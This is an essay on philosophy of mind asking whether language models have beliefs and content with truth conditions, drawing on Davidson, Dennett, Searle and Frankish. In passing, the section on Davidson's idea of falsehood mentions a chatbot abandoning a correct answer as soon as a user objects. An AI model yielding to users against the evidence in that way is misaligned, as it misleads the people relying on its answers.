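# Do AI systems have thoughts with content? Propositional attitudes, truth conditions and the role of language

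## What intentional content is, and where to look for it in an AI system

Intentionality is the property of being about something. A belief that it will rain soon is about the weather, the name "Napoleon" is about a French emperor, and a blue line on a street map is about a river. Modern use of the term goes back to the philosopher Franz Brentano, who argued in 1874 that every mental phenomenon is directed at an object and that no physical phenomenon is. Chatbots raise doubts about the second half of that claim, because they run on physical hardware and produce sentences about rain, emperors and rivers, many of them true. Philosophers disagree over whether anything in the machine is itself about those things, or whether the aboutness comes entirely from the people who wrote its training text and the people who read its answers.

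An intention to act is just one example of intentionality, on a level with beliefs and fears. Speaks (2007) explains in *Intentionality* that it qualifies because it is about a future action. The thing a word or mental state is about does not have to exist. Speaks counts the name "Zeus" as an example because it purports to be about someone.

### Belief, desire and propositions

Ana sees dark clouds and believes that it will rain soon. She also fears that it will, because her washing is outside, while her neighbour, whose beans are wilting, hopes that it will. Believing, fearing and hoping are propositional attitudes, meaning states directed at a proposition, and here all three are directed at the proposition that it will rain soon. A proposition is what a declarative sentence expresses and what a believer takes to be true. It is either true or false, and it belongs to no particular language.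 The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* gives the example of Galileo, who might have said "La terra si muove" to express the same belief that an English speaker expresses by saying that the earth moves. Philosophers disagree about what kind of thing a proposition is. Gottlob Frege took propositions to be abstract objects outside space and time. Bertrand Russell had at times agreed, but by 1918 he was saying that propositions are nothing.

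Belief and desire differ in what should change when mind and world disagree. If the clouds pass over, Ana's belief was false and she should drop it. If rain soaks the washing, her desire for dry washing was unsatisfied rather than false, and she should have moved the washing. Philosophers say that belief has a mind-to-world direction of fit and desire has a world-to-mind direction of fit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* recounts Elizabeth Anscombe's illustration, in which a shopper carries a list and a detective following the shopper writes one down. The two lists may match word for word, but if the basket holds something else, the shopper has made a mistake in shopping, while the detective has written the wrong thing and should correct the list.

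Action requires both belief and desire. Ana brings the washing in because she believes that rain is coming and wants the washing dry. A neighbour with the same belief but no washing would stay indoors, so even a simple ascription of belief depends on many other attitudes.

The intentional content of a state includes how it presents its object as well as what the object is. Ana may believe that the storm over the hills will arrive by noon but doubt that Storm Dora will, because she doesn't know they are the same storm. Her belief and her doubt have different contents even though they are about the same storm. A belief that it will rain soon also differs from a photograph of the clouds. The photograph records the shape and shade of every cloud but leaves open what, if anything, someone should conclude. The belief combines a concept of rain with a concept of the near future, and Ana can use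 those concepts with a few others to think that it will snow soon or that it rained yesterday. Content that a thinker can have only by having the relevant concepts is called conceptual content. Declarative sentences express this kind of content, which is one reason a machine that produces sentences looks like a better candidate for thought than a camera does.

### How developers make a language model

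A language model is a neural network, a large set of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength, that developers train to predict text. They first cut the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token that might come next:

P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

After "To be or not to", a good model gives "be" a high probability. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's connection strengths to raise the probability of the token that actually came next in the text. The trained network produces text by predicting a token, appending it to the sequence and running again on the longer sequence.

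The network turns each token into a list of numbers. Successive layers revise that list using information from the other tokens, through a mechanism called attention. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", the numbers for "it" come to reflect that "it" refers to the class. Philosophers who ask about a language model's internal states mostly mean these changing lists of numbers.

Pretraining, the first stage of training, can use trillions of words and produces a system that continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then train the same network on sample questions with good answers, and then on human rankings that favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. *What are large language models doing?* (Frankish 2024) discusses chatbots whose networks do not change as a result of conversation. With each new message, the interface sends the network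 the whole exchange again, up to a length limit.

Many models now take images as well as text. Some have been further trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer, although *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) cites evidence that the validity of those steps can be a poor guide to whether the answer is correct. Software can also connect a model to search engines, databases and other programs, so that it takes an action, receives the result and chooses the next action. People call this combination an agent. An argument that assumes the system has only ever received text applies most directly to a pretrained network with nothing attached. It needs extra steps to apply to an agent that checks a weather station and reschedules a delivery.

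Finding out whether a language model believes anything requires examining the trained system, not just its training objective. Millière and Buckner use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring, from the fact that developers trained a network to predict tokens, that it does nothing else. This inference ignores later training, which has other aims. It also treats the objective that shaped a system as a full description of the result, as if someone concluded from natural selection that animals do nothing but reproduce. Rejecting the inference does not show that any model has beliefs.

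### Three questions about one answer

Frankish asked ChatGPT 3.5 where the novelist Honoré de Balzac was married, and it answered that Balzac married Ewelina Hańska in Berdychiv, Ukraine. We can ask whether that sentence means anything, whether some pattern of activity in the network represents Balzac, the town or the wedding, and whether ChatGPT believes that Balzac married there and wanted to tell Frankish so. People often treat these as a single question about whether the machine "understands". Millière and Buckner rightly separate them, because an answer to one does not answer the others.

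If, as we can assume for now, the sentence means in the chatbot's reply what it would mean in a biography, a reader can learn from it where the wedding took place. In another of Frankish's trials, the model answered that the wedding was in Paris, and that sentence is just as meaningful, though false. But the meaning of these sentences doesn't settle what ChatGPT believes. In Chekhov's play *Three Sisters*, Tchebutykin reads in a newspaper that Balzac was married in Berdichev (an older spelling of the same town's name) and repeats the sentence aloud, and Irina repeats it after him. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose discussion of the scene Frankish quotes, asked whether either of them believed it. We can't tell from the sentence's meaning, which is the same in the newspaper as when either character says it. If a speaker can utter a meaningful sentence without believing it, presumably a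 chatbot can too.

The answer depends on what a belief is. Frankish sorts theories of belief into deep and shallow ones. On a deep theory, a belief is an internal state that represents the world and that the system can use to reason and make decisions. On a shallow theory, having a belief is being disposed to respond appropriately across a wide range of situations, whatever goes on inside. Frankish adopts a shallow theory, partly to give the machine the benefit of the doubt, and asks ChatGPT further questions. It answers that Balzac was not in Rome on his wedding day, that his bride was also in Berdychiv, and that a fan of Balzac who wants to see where he married should go there. Frankish concludes that anyone who wants to predict such answers has to credit the model with the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv, and so, on the shallow theory, the model has that belief.

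But he denies that ChatGPT wants to inform anyone, because wanting to communicate comes from needs that communication serves, and he thinks the model has no needs. The only desire he attributes to it is a desire to play what he calls the chat game, which consists of producing text that is cooperative by human standards. So even a generous policy of attributing attitudes gives the model beliefs but almost no desires.

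Frankish describes the test as informal. It used one model that is now old, and by his own account the model sometimes gave inconsistent or incoherent replies. His case against communicative desires depends on the premise that desires require needs, which someone who thinks training can instil goals directly will not accept. But a reader can reject both of his verdicts and still agree on what the sentence about Berdychiv means.

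Whether a system has internal representations is a separate question from whether it has beliefs. Millière and Buckner give an example from grammar. A model that continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "are" rather than "is" has to keep track of the fact that the subject is plural, despite the singular noun in between. Researchers can train a small classifier, called a probe, to read singular or plural from the network's activity. In one study they erased the information about number, and the model got worse at making verbs agree, so the network uses this information as well as carrying it. Millière and Buckner add that a genuine representation must also be capable of being wrong, which requires some account of what the state is *supposed* to track. Even if the state passes that test, it represents a fact about grammar, and few people would call it a belief. Human brains have plenty of states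 like it, for instance in early visual processing. A shallow theorist can ascribe beliefs to a system without examining its internal states.

### Original and derived content

Answering yes to any of these questions leaves open where the content comes from. Speaks gives the example of a map of South Bend, Indiana, on which a curving blue stripe is about the St. Joseph River. The stripe's content is derived, because it comes from how mapmakers and readers use blue stripes. Under another convention, the same stripe could stand for a bus route. Ana's belief about the rain seems different, since it is about rain whether or not anyone interprets it. Content that does not come from the content of something else is original. Brentano's defenders can use this distinction to answer the objection that maps, words and fuel gauges are about things without being minds. They can say that only mental states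 have *original* content. On this view, the blue stripe gets its content from the thoughts of mapmakers, and the chatbot's sentence about Berdychiv might get its content in the same way from the thoughts of people who wrote about Balzac.

A thermostat is a harder case than a map. Its sensor responds to the warmth of the room whether or not anyone looks at it, and in that sense it carries information about temperature, much as smoke carries information about fire. The philosopher Fred Dretske thought that this amounts to some degree of intentionality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the main difficulty, which is explaining error. A lighted match held under the thermostat will make it switch the heating off in a cold room. That looks like a mistake about the room, yet the sensor has responded accurately to the warmth that reached it. We can call it mistaken only if we add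 that its job is to track the room's temperature, and an engineer gave it that job.

Searle (1980) argues in *Minds, brains, and programs* that we speak metaphorically when we say a thermostat perceives changes in temperature. Our tools are extensions of our purposes, so we attribute our own intentionality to them. On his view, nothing about machine minds follows from such talk.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, also starts from the thermostat but reaches a different conclusion. He proposes crediting it with about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, then grants that even this is too generous, because it has no concept of heat or of a boiler. The same mechanism, connected to other equipment, could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train, so its states are about this boiler only because someone attached it to this boiler. Dennett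 then imagines enriching the device's connections to the world. It gets an eye that can pick out shivering occupants, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold, and the ability to choose and buy its own fuel. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do without internal changes, and the number of other things its states could be about. Eventually, Dennett argues, the device fits its surroundings so closely that it has beliefs about heat and about this very room.

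*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* accepts part of Dennett's view but adds a "unity condition", under which talk of wanting and thinking is appropriate where it brings together behaviour that no single mechanical explanation covers. An animal that seeks food in many ways, prompted by many different cues, meets the condition. An ordinary thermostat seems to fail it, since one simple mechanism accounts for everything it does.

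Searle and Dennett disagree mainly about whether adding enough connections could turn a device's borrowed content into content of its own, or would only give people more to read into it. Dennett does not think there is a sharp line to cross. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that the supposedly original content of human minds is itself a product of natural selection. A language model fits awkwardly into his account. It handles far more relations among words than the improved thermostat would need, but a model trained on text alone has no sensors.

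### Consciousness

Whether an AI system is conscious, in the sense that there is something it is like to be that system, is a separate question. Most philosophers think that explaining aboutness would not by itself explain conscious experience. Ordinary beliefs also suggest that the two are separate, since Ana still believes that it will rain when she answers the phone and thinks of other things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a speaker's knowledge of grammar, which, if it is knowledge at all, is mostly unconscious. But some philosophers hold that content derives from consciousness, and Searle came to argue that a mental state must be at least potentially conscious. Anyone who accepts such a view and thinks that current models could not be conscious can conclude that they have no beliefs without examining their replies, while anyone who rejects it still has to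 examine them.

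## Three properties of propositional attitudes

In *Problems of Rationality* (2004), the American philosopher Donald Davidson attributes three properties to propositional attitudes such as beliefs, desires and intentions. Their contents can be expressed in sentences that can be true or false. They exist only in networks, where each attitude depends on others. And their contents parallel the meanings of sentences. Davidson doesn't number these properties, but all three appear in the volume's opening essay, "The Problem of Objectivity", which began as a 1994 lecture in Leuven.

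### Truth conditions

The truth conditions of a sentence or belief are how the world must be for it to be true. Davidson's example is the proposition that it rained in Perth, Australia, on 1 May 1912. He understands what would have had to happen that day for the proposition to be true, although he neither believes nor disbelieves it and doesn't care whether it is true. So a person can know the truth conditions of a proposition without being able to check it. The contents of attitudes other than belief have truth conditions too. The rain that would make Ana's belief true would also fulfil her neighbour's hope.

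Philosophers often state truth conditions in a form that comes from the logician Alfred Tarski, and they call the result a T-sentence:

"Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white.

The quoted words name a German sentence, and the words after "if and only if" state in English the condition under which it is true. Tarski required that a definition of truth for a language imply a correct T-sentence for every sentence in it. No finite list of T-sentences could do this, because a language has no longest sentence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Davidson* explains that Davidson wanted a theory with finitely many axioms, which would show how people with finite minds can understand sentences they have never heard.

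A toy language shows how such a theory works. It has two names, two predicates, and the words "nicht" (not) and "und" (and). The words are German, but the grammar is simpler because "nicht" always goes at the front of the sentence it negates and every "und" sentence has brackets round it.

1. "Rom" refers to Rome.
2. "Wien" refers to Vienna.
3. "ist alt" is true of a thing if and only if that thing is old.
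4. "ist groß" is true of a thing if and only if that thing is large.
5. A name followed by a predicate is a sentence. It is true if and only if the predicate is true of what the name refers to.
6. "nicht" followed by a sentence is a sentence. It is true if and only if the sentence after "nicht" is not true.
7. Two sentences with "und" between them and brackets round them are a sentence. It is true if and only if both are true.

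Now take "(Rom ist alt und nicht Wien ist groß)" and work inwards.

- By axiom 7, the whole sentence is true if and only if "Rom ist alt" is true and "nicht Wien ist groß" is true.
- By axioms 1, 3 and 5, "Rom ist alt" is true if and only if Rome is old.
- By axiom 6, "nicht Wien ist groß" is true if and only if "Wien ist groß" is not true.
- By axioms 2, 4 and 5, "Wien ist groß" is true if and only if Vienna is large.
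- Therefore "(Rom ist alt und nicht Wien ist groß)" is true if and only if Rome is old and Vienna is not large.

The last line is a T-sentence, and each step of the derivation used either what a word contributes or a rule for combining words. The same seven axioms cover infinitely many sentences, because "nicht" and "und" can apply to sentences that already contain them.

Davidson thought that a language this simple was too poor for thought. Two names and two predicates make only four simple sentences. Someone could state the truth conditions of those four one by one and work out the rest from the rules for "nicht" and "und", without supposing that "Rom" refers to anything. He therefore saw no compelling reason to think that a creature with only such a language had any conception of objects. Words like "some" and "all", and pronouns that refer back, change this. "Some city is old and it is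 large" is true only if a single city is both, so a theory of its truth conditions has to take account of objects and not just whole sentences. Davidson required a thinker to have at least this much structure.

Truth conditions also leave out part of what a sentence means. "If and only if" requires only that the two sides be true together or false together, and grass is in fact green, so this T-sentence is also true:

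"Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if grass is green.

The T-sentence "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if grass is green" is true, but no one would offer "grass is green" as a translation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two of Davidson's replies to this problem. First, a T-sentence has to follow from axioms that also apply to other sentences. If a theory gets the odd result by taking "Schnee" to refer to grass and "ist weiss" to be true of green things, it also implies that "Milch ist weiss" is true if and only if milk is green. That is false, since milk is white and the German sentence is true. Second, T-sentences are meant as laws about speakers, and laws cover situations that never arise. If snow had been black, "Schnee ist weiss" would have been false even if grass was still green.

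These replies answer the grass example, but they don't rule out a subtler theory on which "ist weiss" is true of a thing if and only if it is white and 2 + 2 = 4. The theory's T-sentences would be true in every possible situation, yet German speakers who call snow white are not talking about arithmetic. Davidson conceded that a T-sentence does not by itself state what a sentence means and that an interpreter must know more than the T-sentences. So truth conditions are a necessary part of content, but two contents can differ even when they have the same truth conditions.

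Davidson argues that a thinker must understand that its beliefs may be false. This requires much more than producing sentences with truth conditions, which a simple machine can do. A weather station that plays a recording of "It is raining" whenever its sensor is wet produces such a sentence, because the words already have a meaning in English. Davidson imagines a robot designed to survive alone in hostile terrain, with sensors, defences and the ability to learn. It could make mistakes only from the point of view of its designers, because nothing in its design gives it the idea that things may not be as they seem. Likewise, an earthworm that eats poison has not mistaken the poison for food. By contrast, someone who believes that there is a dragon in the closet, opens the door and finds none is surprised, and to be surprised she has to recognise a difference between what she thought and what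 is so.

Davidson requires a believer to have an idea of falsehood, not just beliefs that can be false, and this requirement is open to dispute. His argument depends partly on how he chooses to use the word "concept". He reserves it for creatures that can make mistakes by their own standards, because otherwise we would have to credit earthworms with the concept of moisture and sunflowers with the concept of day. A critic can agree about sunflowers and still ask why a dog that digs for a bone in the wrong place needs an *idea* of falsehood to believe something false. But the requirement does have observable consequences. Davidson mentions one in *Externalisms*, a willingness to change one's mind because the change fits better with further observations, and not merely because others disagree. A chatbot that drops a correct answer as soon as a user objects does not show this willingness, while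 one that drops a wrong answer after consulting a reliable source at least behaves as Davidson describes.

### Moderate and strong holism

Holism is the claim that an attitude has its content only through its relations to many others. On Davidson's account, someone who wonders whether she is seeing a black snake must already believe, for example, that a snake is an animal, that it has no feet, that it is smaller than a mountain, and that black things are not green. He does not think there is a fixed list of required beliefs, but if she had none of this sort, nothing would make her thought a thought about snakes.

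Davidson argues for holism by asking what it would be like to have only one belief, such as that the sun is shining. A creature might seek out sunny spots, hang things out to dry and put on sunglasses, but we could build a machine that did all this, and most of us would not credit it with a single thought. To show that it had the belief, the creature would need to be able to believe *falsely* that the sun was shining. It would also have to show that it understood what the sun is and what shining is independently of this one belief, which would require many other beliefs. Someone might object that a creature could have the thought even if nothing in its actual or possible behaviour would show it. Davidson answers that this begs the question by assuming that having a thought does not require being able to demonstrate a grasp of it, but his answer will not persuade anyone who rejects that requirement.

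Davidson also argues from consistency. Suppose we are sure that a woman believes Honolulu is west of Tahiti. If we then interpret one of her remarks as showing that she believes Tahiti is west of Honolulu, we have probably misinterpreted her. His reason is that we identify beliefs largely by their logical relations to one another. People do contradict themselves, but if someone's apparent beliefs about east and west broke the simplest rules most of the time, we would have no grounds for thinking those beliefs were about east and west at all.

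The network connects different kinds of attitude. People want to go to the opera because they believe they will enjoy it, or that a friend wants them there. Someone hopes to win a prize only if she thinks she may. Davidson applies this to a chess computer in "Representation and Interpretation", another essay in the volume. Wanting to win at chess requires some idea of winning in general, which involves the ideas of a rule and a game. An ordinary desire also competes with other desires and can fade after repeated frustration.

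The same essay describes a computer that stores timetables, from which we can learn that Alitalia Flight 19 leaves Turin for London on Tuesdays at 8:30. Davidson denies that the computer knows this, because it does not know what a flight is, where Turin is or that Tuesday is a day of the week. He accepts that programmers could add such facts. But until the system contains much of the basic information that people have, he would say only that facts are represented in it, not that it has beliefs about them. He does not specify how much information is enough, because he sees a continuum of cases and little point in deciding exactly where thought begins.

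A language model's training text contains a great deal about Turin and Tuesdays, so the model doesn't lack information as the timetable computer did. Holism instead raises the question of whether the model's attitudes depend on one another. If it comes to treat the flight as leaving from Milan, its answers about which airport to go to and which train to catch should also change. Frankish tested a few connections of this kind with his follow-up questions about Balzac's bride and a visit to Rome.

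All of this supports the moderate claim that a belief needs many other beliefs. Most objections to holism concern a much stronger claim that goes by the same name. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore, who attacked holism in *Holism: A Shopper's Guide* (1992), define a holistic property as one that a thing can have only if many other things have it too. Ludwig (1993), in *Is Content Holism Incoherent?*, replies that this is not enough for content holism, because a mind might need many thoughts without the content of any one depending on the content of another. He therefore defines a strong version, on which the content of each thought depends partly on the content of every other thought of the same kind that the person has.

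The consequences are bizarre. Write Q(t) for the set of a person's thoughts at time t. Strong holism implies that

if Q(t) and Q(t′) have even one thought in common, then Q(t) = Q(t′).

So if Ana learns on Tuesday that her bus now leaves at nine, she can no longer have the belief about rain that she had on Monday. She and her neighbour cannot share one belief without sharing all of them. They cannot even disagree about the rain, since one of them would have to deny what the other believes. Ludwig points out that a psychological law linking thoughts with particular contents would in practice never cover two people, or one person for more than a moment.

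Holists want to defend only the moderate claim, but critics argue that they can't. If some of Ana's beliefs help to fix what she means by "snake" and others don't, we should be able to tell which do. A traditional answer is that her belief that snakes are animals helps because it is true by virtue of meaning, while her belief that a snake lives under the shed only reports a fact. But the philosopher W. V. Quine argued that no principled line separates truths of meaning from truths of fact, and Davidson agreed. Without such a line, the critics say, we have to count either every connection, which leads to strong holism, or none. Fodor preferred to count none, and held that a thought can have its content independently of the thinker's other thoughts.

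Davidson rejects that choice. He thinks differences of degree remain even without a sharp line. His belief that it is raining today adds almost nothing to the content of his other beliefs about rain, while his belief that rain comes from drops condensing in water-saturated air adds a great deal. Changes need not spread everywhere either. When a passenger changes seats, an aeroplane's centre of gravity shifts, which changes every part's relation to that centre, but one compensating move restores all those relations. Davidson says that two people share a thought when their states of mind are similar enough for each to interpret the other. Malpas, in *Davidson's Holism*, quotes him as calling his holism "mainly a logical constraint", but thinks that Davidson's ideas lead to a far more radical view.

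The appeal to similarity accounts for everyday communication, but similarity itself needs explaining. If Ana and her neighbour have similar beliefs about snakes because they share most of their beliefs about animals, we need to know what sharing *those* beliefs consists in. Davidson can answer that similarity is a matter of how well the two understand each other in practice. That may be enough for conversation, but a psychologist looking for exact laws will find it vague. Ludwig describes a position between the extremes, which he calls molecularism, on which contents come in groups, so that a belief about snakes needs some beliefs about animals and bodies but none about buses. He doubts that anyone has seriously held the strong view, which he considers self-contradictory as well as false. A molecularist still has to say what belongs in each group, but the groups can have vague boundaries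 without every change altering every belief.

Ludwig also separates holism about content from a point about evidence. An interpreter who assigns beliefs to a speaker must weigh all the assignments together against everything the speaker says and does. Ludwig remarks that we evaluate theories of comets in the same way, and no one infers that what makes one comet a comet depends on all the others. Researchers who need hundreds of a chatbot's answers before they can ascribe one belief to it have therefore learned that the evidence is hard to interpret, but they have not yet shown that the belief's content depends on hundreds of other beliefs. Strong holism also gives no special reason to doubt that machines have beliefs, since it would prevent two humans from sharing a belief just as it would prevent a model and a human from sharing one.

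### Reports of speech and belief

English uses the same construction to report what people say and what they think. "Lois said that Superman can fly" and "Lois believes that Superman can fly" contain the same that-clause, which gives the content of her remark or belief. Neither report has to use Lois's own words, as a direct quotation would, just as an English sentence can report what Galileo said in Italian.

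Davidson takes the parallel between thoughts and sentences to cover logic as well as grammar. If one thought implies or supports another, the sentences that express them stand in the same relation. The belief that it is wet and windy can be true only if it is wet, just as the sentence "It is wet and windy" can be true only if "It is wet" is true. He allows that some thoughts may be impossible to express in any language, but he doubts that this would affect holism.

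Lois Lane, the reporter in the Superman comics, doesn't know that her colleague Clark Kent is Superman. In most sentences, we can swap two names for the same person without turning a truth into a falsehood. If Lois photographed Superman, she photographed Clark Kent, whether she knows it or not. But the swap can fail in reports of belief. "Lois believes that Superman can fly" is true, but "Lois believes that Clark Kent can fly" seems false. The swap can fail in reports of speech too. Lois has told her readers that Superman can fly, but she would be astonished to read that she had said Clark Kent can.

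Gottlob Frege explained this by proposing that a name has a sense, a way of presenting its bearer, as well as a bearer. On his view, a name inside a that-clause stands for its sense, so "Superman" and "Clark Kent" contribute different things to the report. Other philosophers think that a name contributes only its bearer. To them, Lois does, strictly speaking, believe that Clark Kent can fly, and the report is merely misleading about how she would put it. Both sides need the difference between the two ways of thinking to explain why Lois shouts for Superman, and not for Clark, when a car hangs off a bridge.

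The toy theory cannot capture this difference. Suppose we add a third name, "Roma", with the axiom that it refers to Rome. The theory then gives "Roma ist alt" and "Rom ist alt" the same truth conditions, although someone could accept one sentence and doubt the other, as Ana did with her two ways of referring to one storm. This is the second kind of case, after the arithmetic one, in which the content of a belief is more fine-grained than its truth conditions.

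A machine with beliefs should therefore be able to represent one thing in two ways and treat the two representations differently. A thermostat can't do this. It switches on the heating when the room falls below 20°C, which is the same as 68°F, and nothing in it corresponds to one description rather than the other. But even a simple customer database can. If a clerk enters a woman twice, under her maiden name and her married name, and later updates the address in only one record, the program may send her bill to the right house and her parcel to the wrong one. Few people would say that the database has beliefs about her. Treating two names differently is therefore only weak evidence of belief, in a chatbot as well as a database. It would be stronger evidence in a system that could also discover that both names belonged to one person and then combine the information stored under them.

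### Whether thought or language comes first

If thoughts and sentences have parallel contents, one might explain the other. H. P. Grice argued from 1957 onwards that thought explains language. When Ana calls "Rain!" over the fence, she means that it is raining because she intends her neighbour to believe it, partly by recognising that intention. Grice hoped to explain the meaning of words by regular patterns in what speakers intend by them. Fodor also explained language by thought, but he located the content of thought in symbols inside the head, which he called a language of thought. On Grice's view, a machine without intentions means nothing by its sentences, even if readers understand them well. On Fodor's view, we would have to find out whether a machine's internal states have content before we could say that its sentences express thoughts.

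This order fits much of what we see in infants and animals, which seem to want and expect things before they can talk, or without ever talking. Davidson replies that skill is poor evidence of thought. A fly evades the swatter with gyroscope-like organs that stabilise its flight, and it reacts far too quickly to be thinking. He also doubts that we can define words' meanings by their purposes. A man who says "You are a bull" may sincerely mistake his listener's species, or he may be calling the listener stubborn, joking that the listener expects share prices to rise, or reminding him of his birthday. The words have the same literal meaning each time. A follower of Grice can answer that literal meaning comes from the standard intentions of a whole community, and that the jokes depend on that meaning. Davidson's more general objection is that an intention to make a neighbour believe that it is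 raining already has a proposition as its content, and arises from beliefs and desires that also have propositional content. Explaining meaning by such intentions therefore assumes much of what it is supposed to explain.

Other philosophers explain thought by way of language. Wilfrid Sellars held that we model our idea of silent thought on speaking aloud, and Michael Dummett held that a philosophical account of thought has to go through an account of language. If they are right, a machine that really used language would have most of what thinking requires, and the dispute would shift to whether producing text amounts to using a language. This approach has trouble explaining learning, because a child who works out what "dog" applies to seems to be thinking already. It also has trouble with assertion, because to assert something sincerely is to express a belief, so a full description of how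 people use sentences appears to mention beliefs from the start.

Davidson thinks that belief, desire and meaning are equally basic and that none of them can be analysed in terms of the others. Part of his argument is that what people say and do always depends on more than one of them. If a stranger says "Es regnet" under a clear sky, he may have a false belief about the weather, or the words may not mean what we thought. Similarly, someone who turns down a bet on rain may consider rain unlikely or may not want the prize. In the 1920s, Frank Ramsey showed how to measure belief and desire separately from a suitable pattern of choices among bets. Davidson extended the method to meaning. He derives what a person believes, what the person wants and what sentences mean from the pattern of the person's preferences about which of two sentences should be true. This was part of his work on what he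 called radical interpretation, the task of understanding a speaker with no prior knowledge of their language or beliefs.

Davidson gives neither thought nor language priority, but he argues that all propositional attitudes depend on language. On his view, a creature that has never had a language has no thoughts with propositional content. He denies that this dependence explains thought. In *Externalisms*, he observes that wherever there is language there is already thought, so language cannot be easier to explain than thought. He does think that we can study thought by studying language.

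*Language and Thought* (2013) objects that people interpret nonlinguistic utterances before they interpret linguistic ones. A groan or a cry of alarm might be an example. If the objection is right, an interpreter can begin to attribute states of mind before assigning a meaning to any sentence, and does not have to attribute thoughts and meanings together. Davidson could reply that a hearer can tell from a cry that someone is frightened, but not which proposition, if any, the person believes. A mother who hears her baby scream at a dog may be certain that the baby is afraid of it but have no way of telling whether the baby believes that it will bite, that it is too close or that it is a dog.

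## Davidson's view: a thinking machine needs a shared world

In "Turing's Test" (1990) and "Representation and Interpretation", Davidson held that an artificial device could think, but only if it had learned from dealing with things in a world it shared with other speakers. His claim that thought depends on language therefore does not favour chatbots over dogs merely because chatbots produce sentences. His reasons come from his account of how people understand one another.

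### Radical interpretation and the principle of charity

Suppose Ana finds herself alone with a man who speaks only Hungarian, a language she doesn't know. He says "Esik" when rain starts to fall, and shakes his head at the word when the sky is clear. She guesses that:

"Esik" is true, when he says it, if and only if it is raining.

This is a simple case of radical interpretation. Ana can observe which sentences the man accepts and in what circumstances, and from this she must work out both what his words mean and what he believes. But the same evidence fits another theory, on which "Esik" means that it is dry and he is wrong about the weather every time he speaks. Watching him in more rain would not refute this theory, because Ana could explain each new case as another mistake.

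She rules the theory out by assuming that he is mostly right about what is in front of him. Davidson calls this kind of assumption charity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides charity into two principles, correspondence and coherence. Ana follows correspondence when she interprets the man as mostly believing what she takes to be true about his surroundings. She follows coherence when she interprets his beliefs as mostly consistent with one another. If he accepts "Nem esik" exactly when he rejects "Esik", she should take "nem" to mean "not". Similar constraints apply to desires. If he seems to prefer tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea, Ana will suspect that he changed his mind, or that she misunderstood the choices, before she concludes that his preferences are circular.

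Charity is what lets us find other people's opinions in the first place, so the name is a little misleading if it suggests that Davidson is recommending kindness. We can choose whether to take a generous view of opinions only once we have largely worked out what they are. Someone looking for thoughts has to find a pattern that is largely rational by her own standards, whereas an astronomer does not have to find black holes rational. Ana can still decide that the man has mistaken a sprinkler for rain, because so much else that he says makes sense. Davidson denies only that the man could be wrong about nearly everything. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *conceptual schemes* quotes Davidson's remark that "belief is in its nature veridical", meaning that beliefs are generally true.

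Davidson also concludes that "what we could not interpret is not thought." This is a form of interpretationism, the view that to have attitudes is to be correctly interpretable as having them. Roskies, in *Davidson on Believers*, objects that he conflates what would justify us in ascribing beliefs to a creature with what makes it true that the creature has them. Davidson can answer that we identify beliefs by their relations to one another and to the world, and that an interpreter looks for exactly these relations. But that doesn't rule out a creature whose states have the right relations in ways that no human interpreter could detect.

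### The argument against Turing's test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that by 2000 a computer would have at least a 30 per cent chance of fooling an average interrogator after five minutes, and Davidson thought this prediction was probably right. But a machine can fool people with simple tricks. Akoğlan (2024), in *Dil, Düşünce ve Turing*, describes the first Loebner Prize contest in 1991, where a program called PC Therapist convinced five of the ten judges that it was human. Because the program wrote in a whimsical manner, replies that made little sense seemed excusable.

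Davidson avoids this problem by dropping the contest. His interrogator instead questions a single object and decides whether it thinks. He argues that typed messages are not enough to decide this.

1. Since the interrogator sees only typed replies, they show that the object thinks only if it means something by them.
2. The interrogator can tell that the object means something only by working out what it means.
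3. What the object means depends on how its words are connected with things in the world, and on a history of dealings with things of that sort.
4. Typed replies reveal neither the connections nor the history.
5. Therefore the interrogator cannot tell from typed replies whether the object thinks.

Premise 2 may seem too strong, because Ana could overhear two people speaking Hungarian on a bus and know that they mean something without knowing what. But she can see that they are people, and the interrogator in Turing's set-up can't see who or what is answering.

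Premise 3 is the important one. Davidson grants that an object could reply in good English and appear to know about the world, and that this would be no accident. Somebody's thought must be responsible for the replies, but it could be a programmer's rather than the machine's. A programmer who knows what "dog" applies to might give the machine only rules that connect words with other words. The interrogator would then be right to find meaning in the sentences, but the machine would mean nothing by them.

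If the interrogator knew that a person was typing, he could infer that she had learned her words in the usual way, through encounters with things and other speakers. He can't infer this about a machine, so Davidson lets him watch it. Even if the machine says "That's a dog" whenever a dog walks past, Davidson isn't satisfied. Adapting a case from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, he imagines someone who learned the word "dog" from creatures that look exactly like dogs but aren't, which he calls cogs. When this person sees a real dog and says "dog", she makes a mistake, because her word applies to cogs. A machine may have encountered neither dogs nor cogs if its makers installed the response. The interrogator therefore has to observe it for long enough to see it acquire a history.

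Davidson relies on outward behaviour, as Turing does, but objects that Turing lets the interrogator see too little of it. Turing had considered giving a machine sense organs and teaching it like a child. As Davidson reads him, though, this was only an efficient way to build a thinking machine, and there might be others.

### Swampman and the need for a history

In "Representation and Interpretation", Davidson says that something could think without having been born or being made of the same material as a person. Silicon or reconstituted orange juice would do if it could perform in the same way, and he says his opinion of Daniel Dennett's mind wouldn't change if he learned that Dennett was made of silicon chips. Size and shape matter only if they get in the way of communicating beliefs, feelings and intentions. But a history is essential, because a device must be able to learn and must already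 have learned a great deal from causal interactions with the world.

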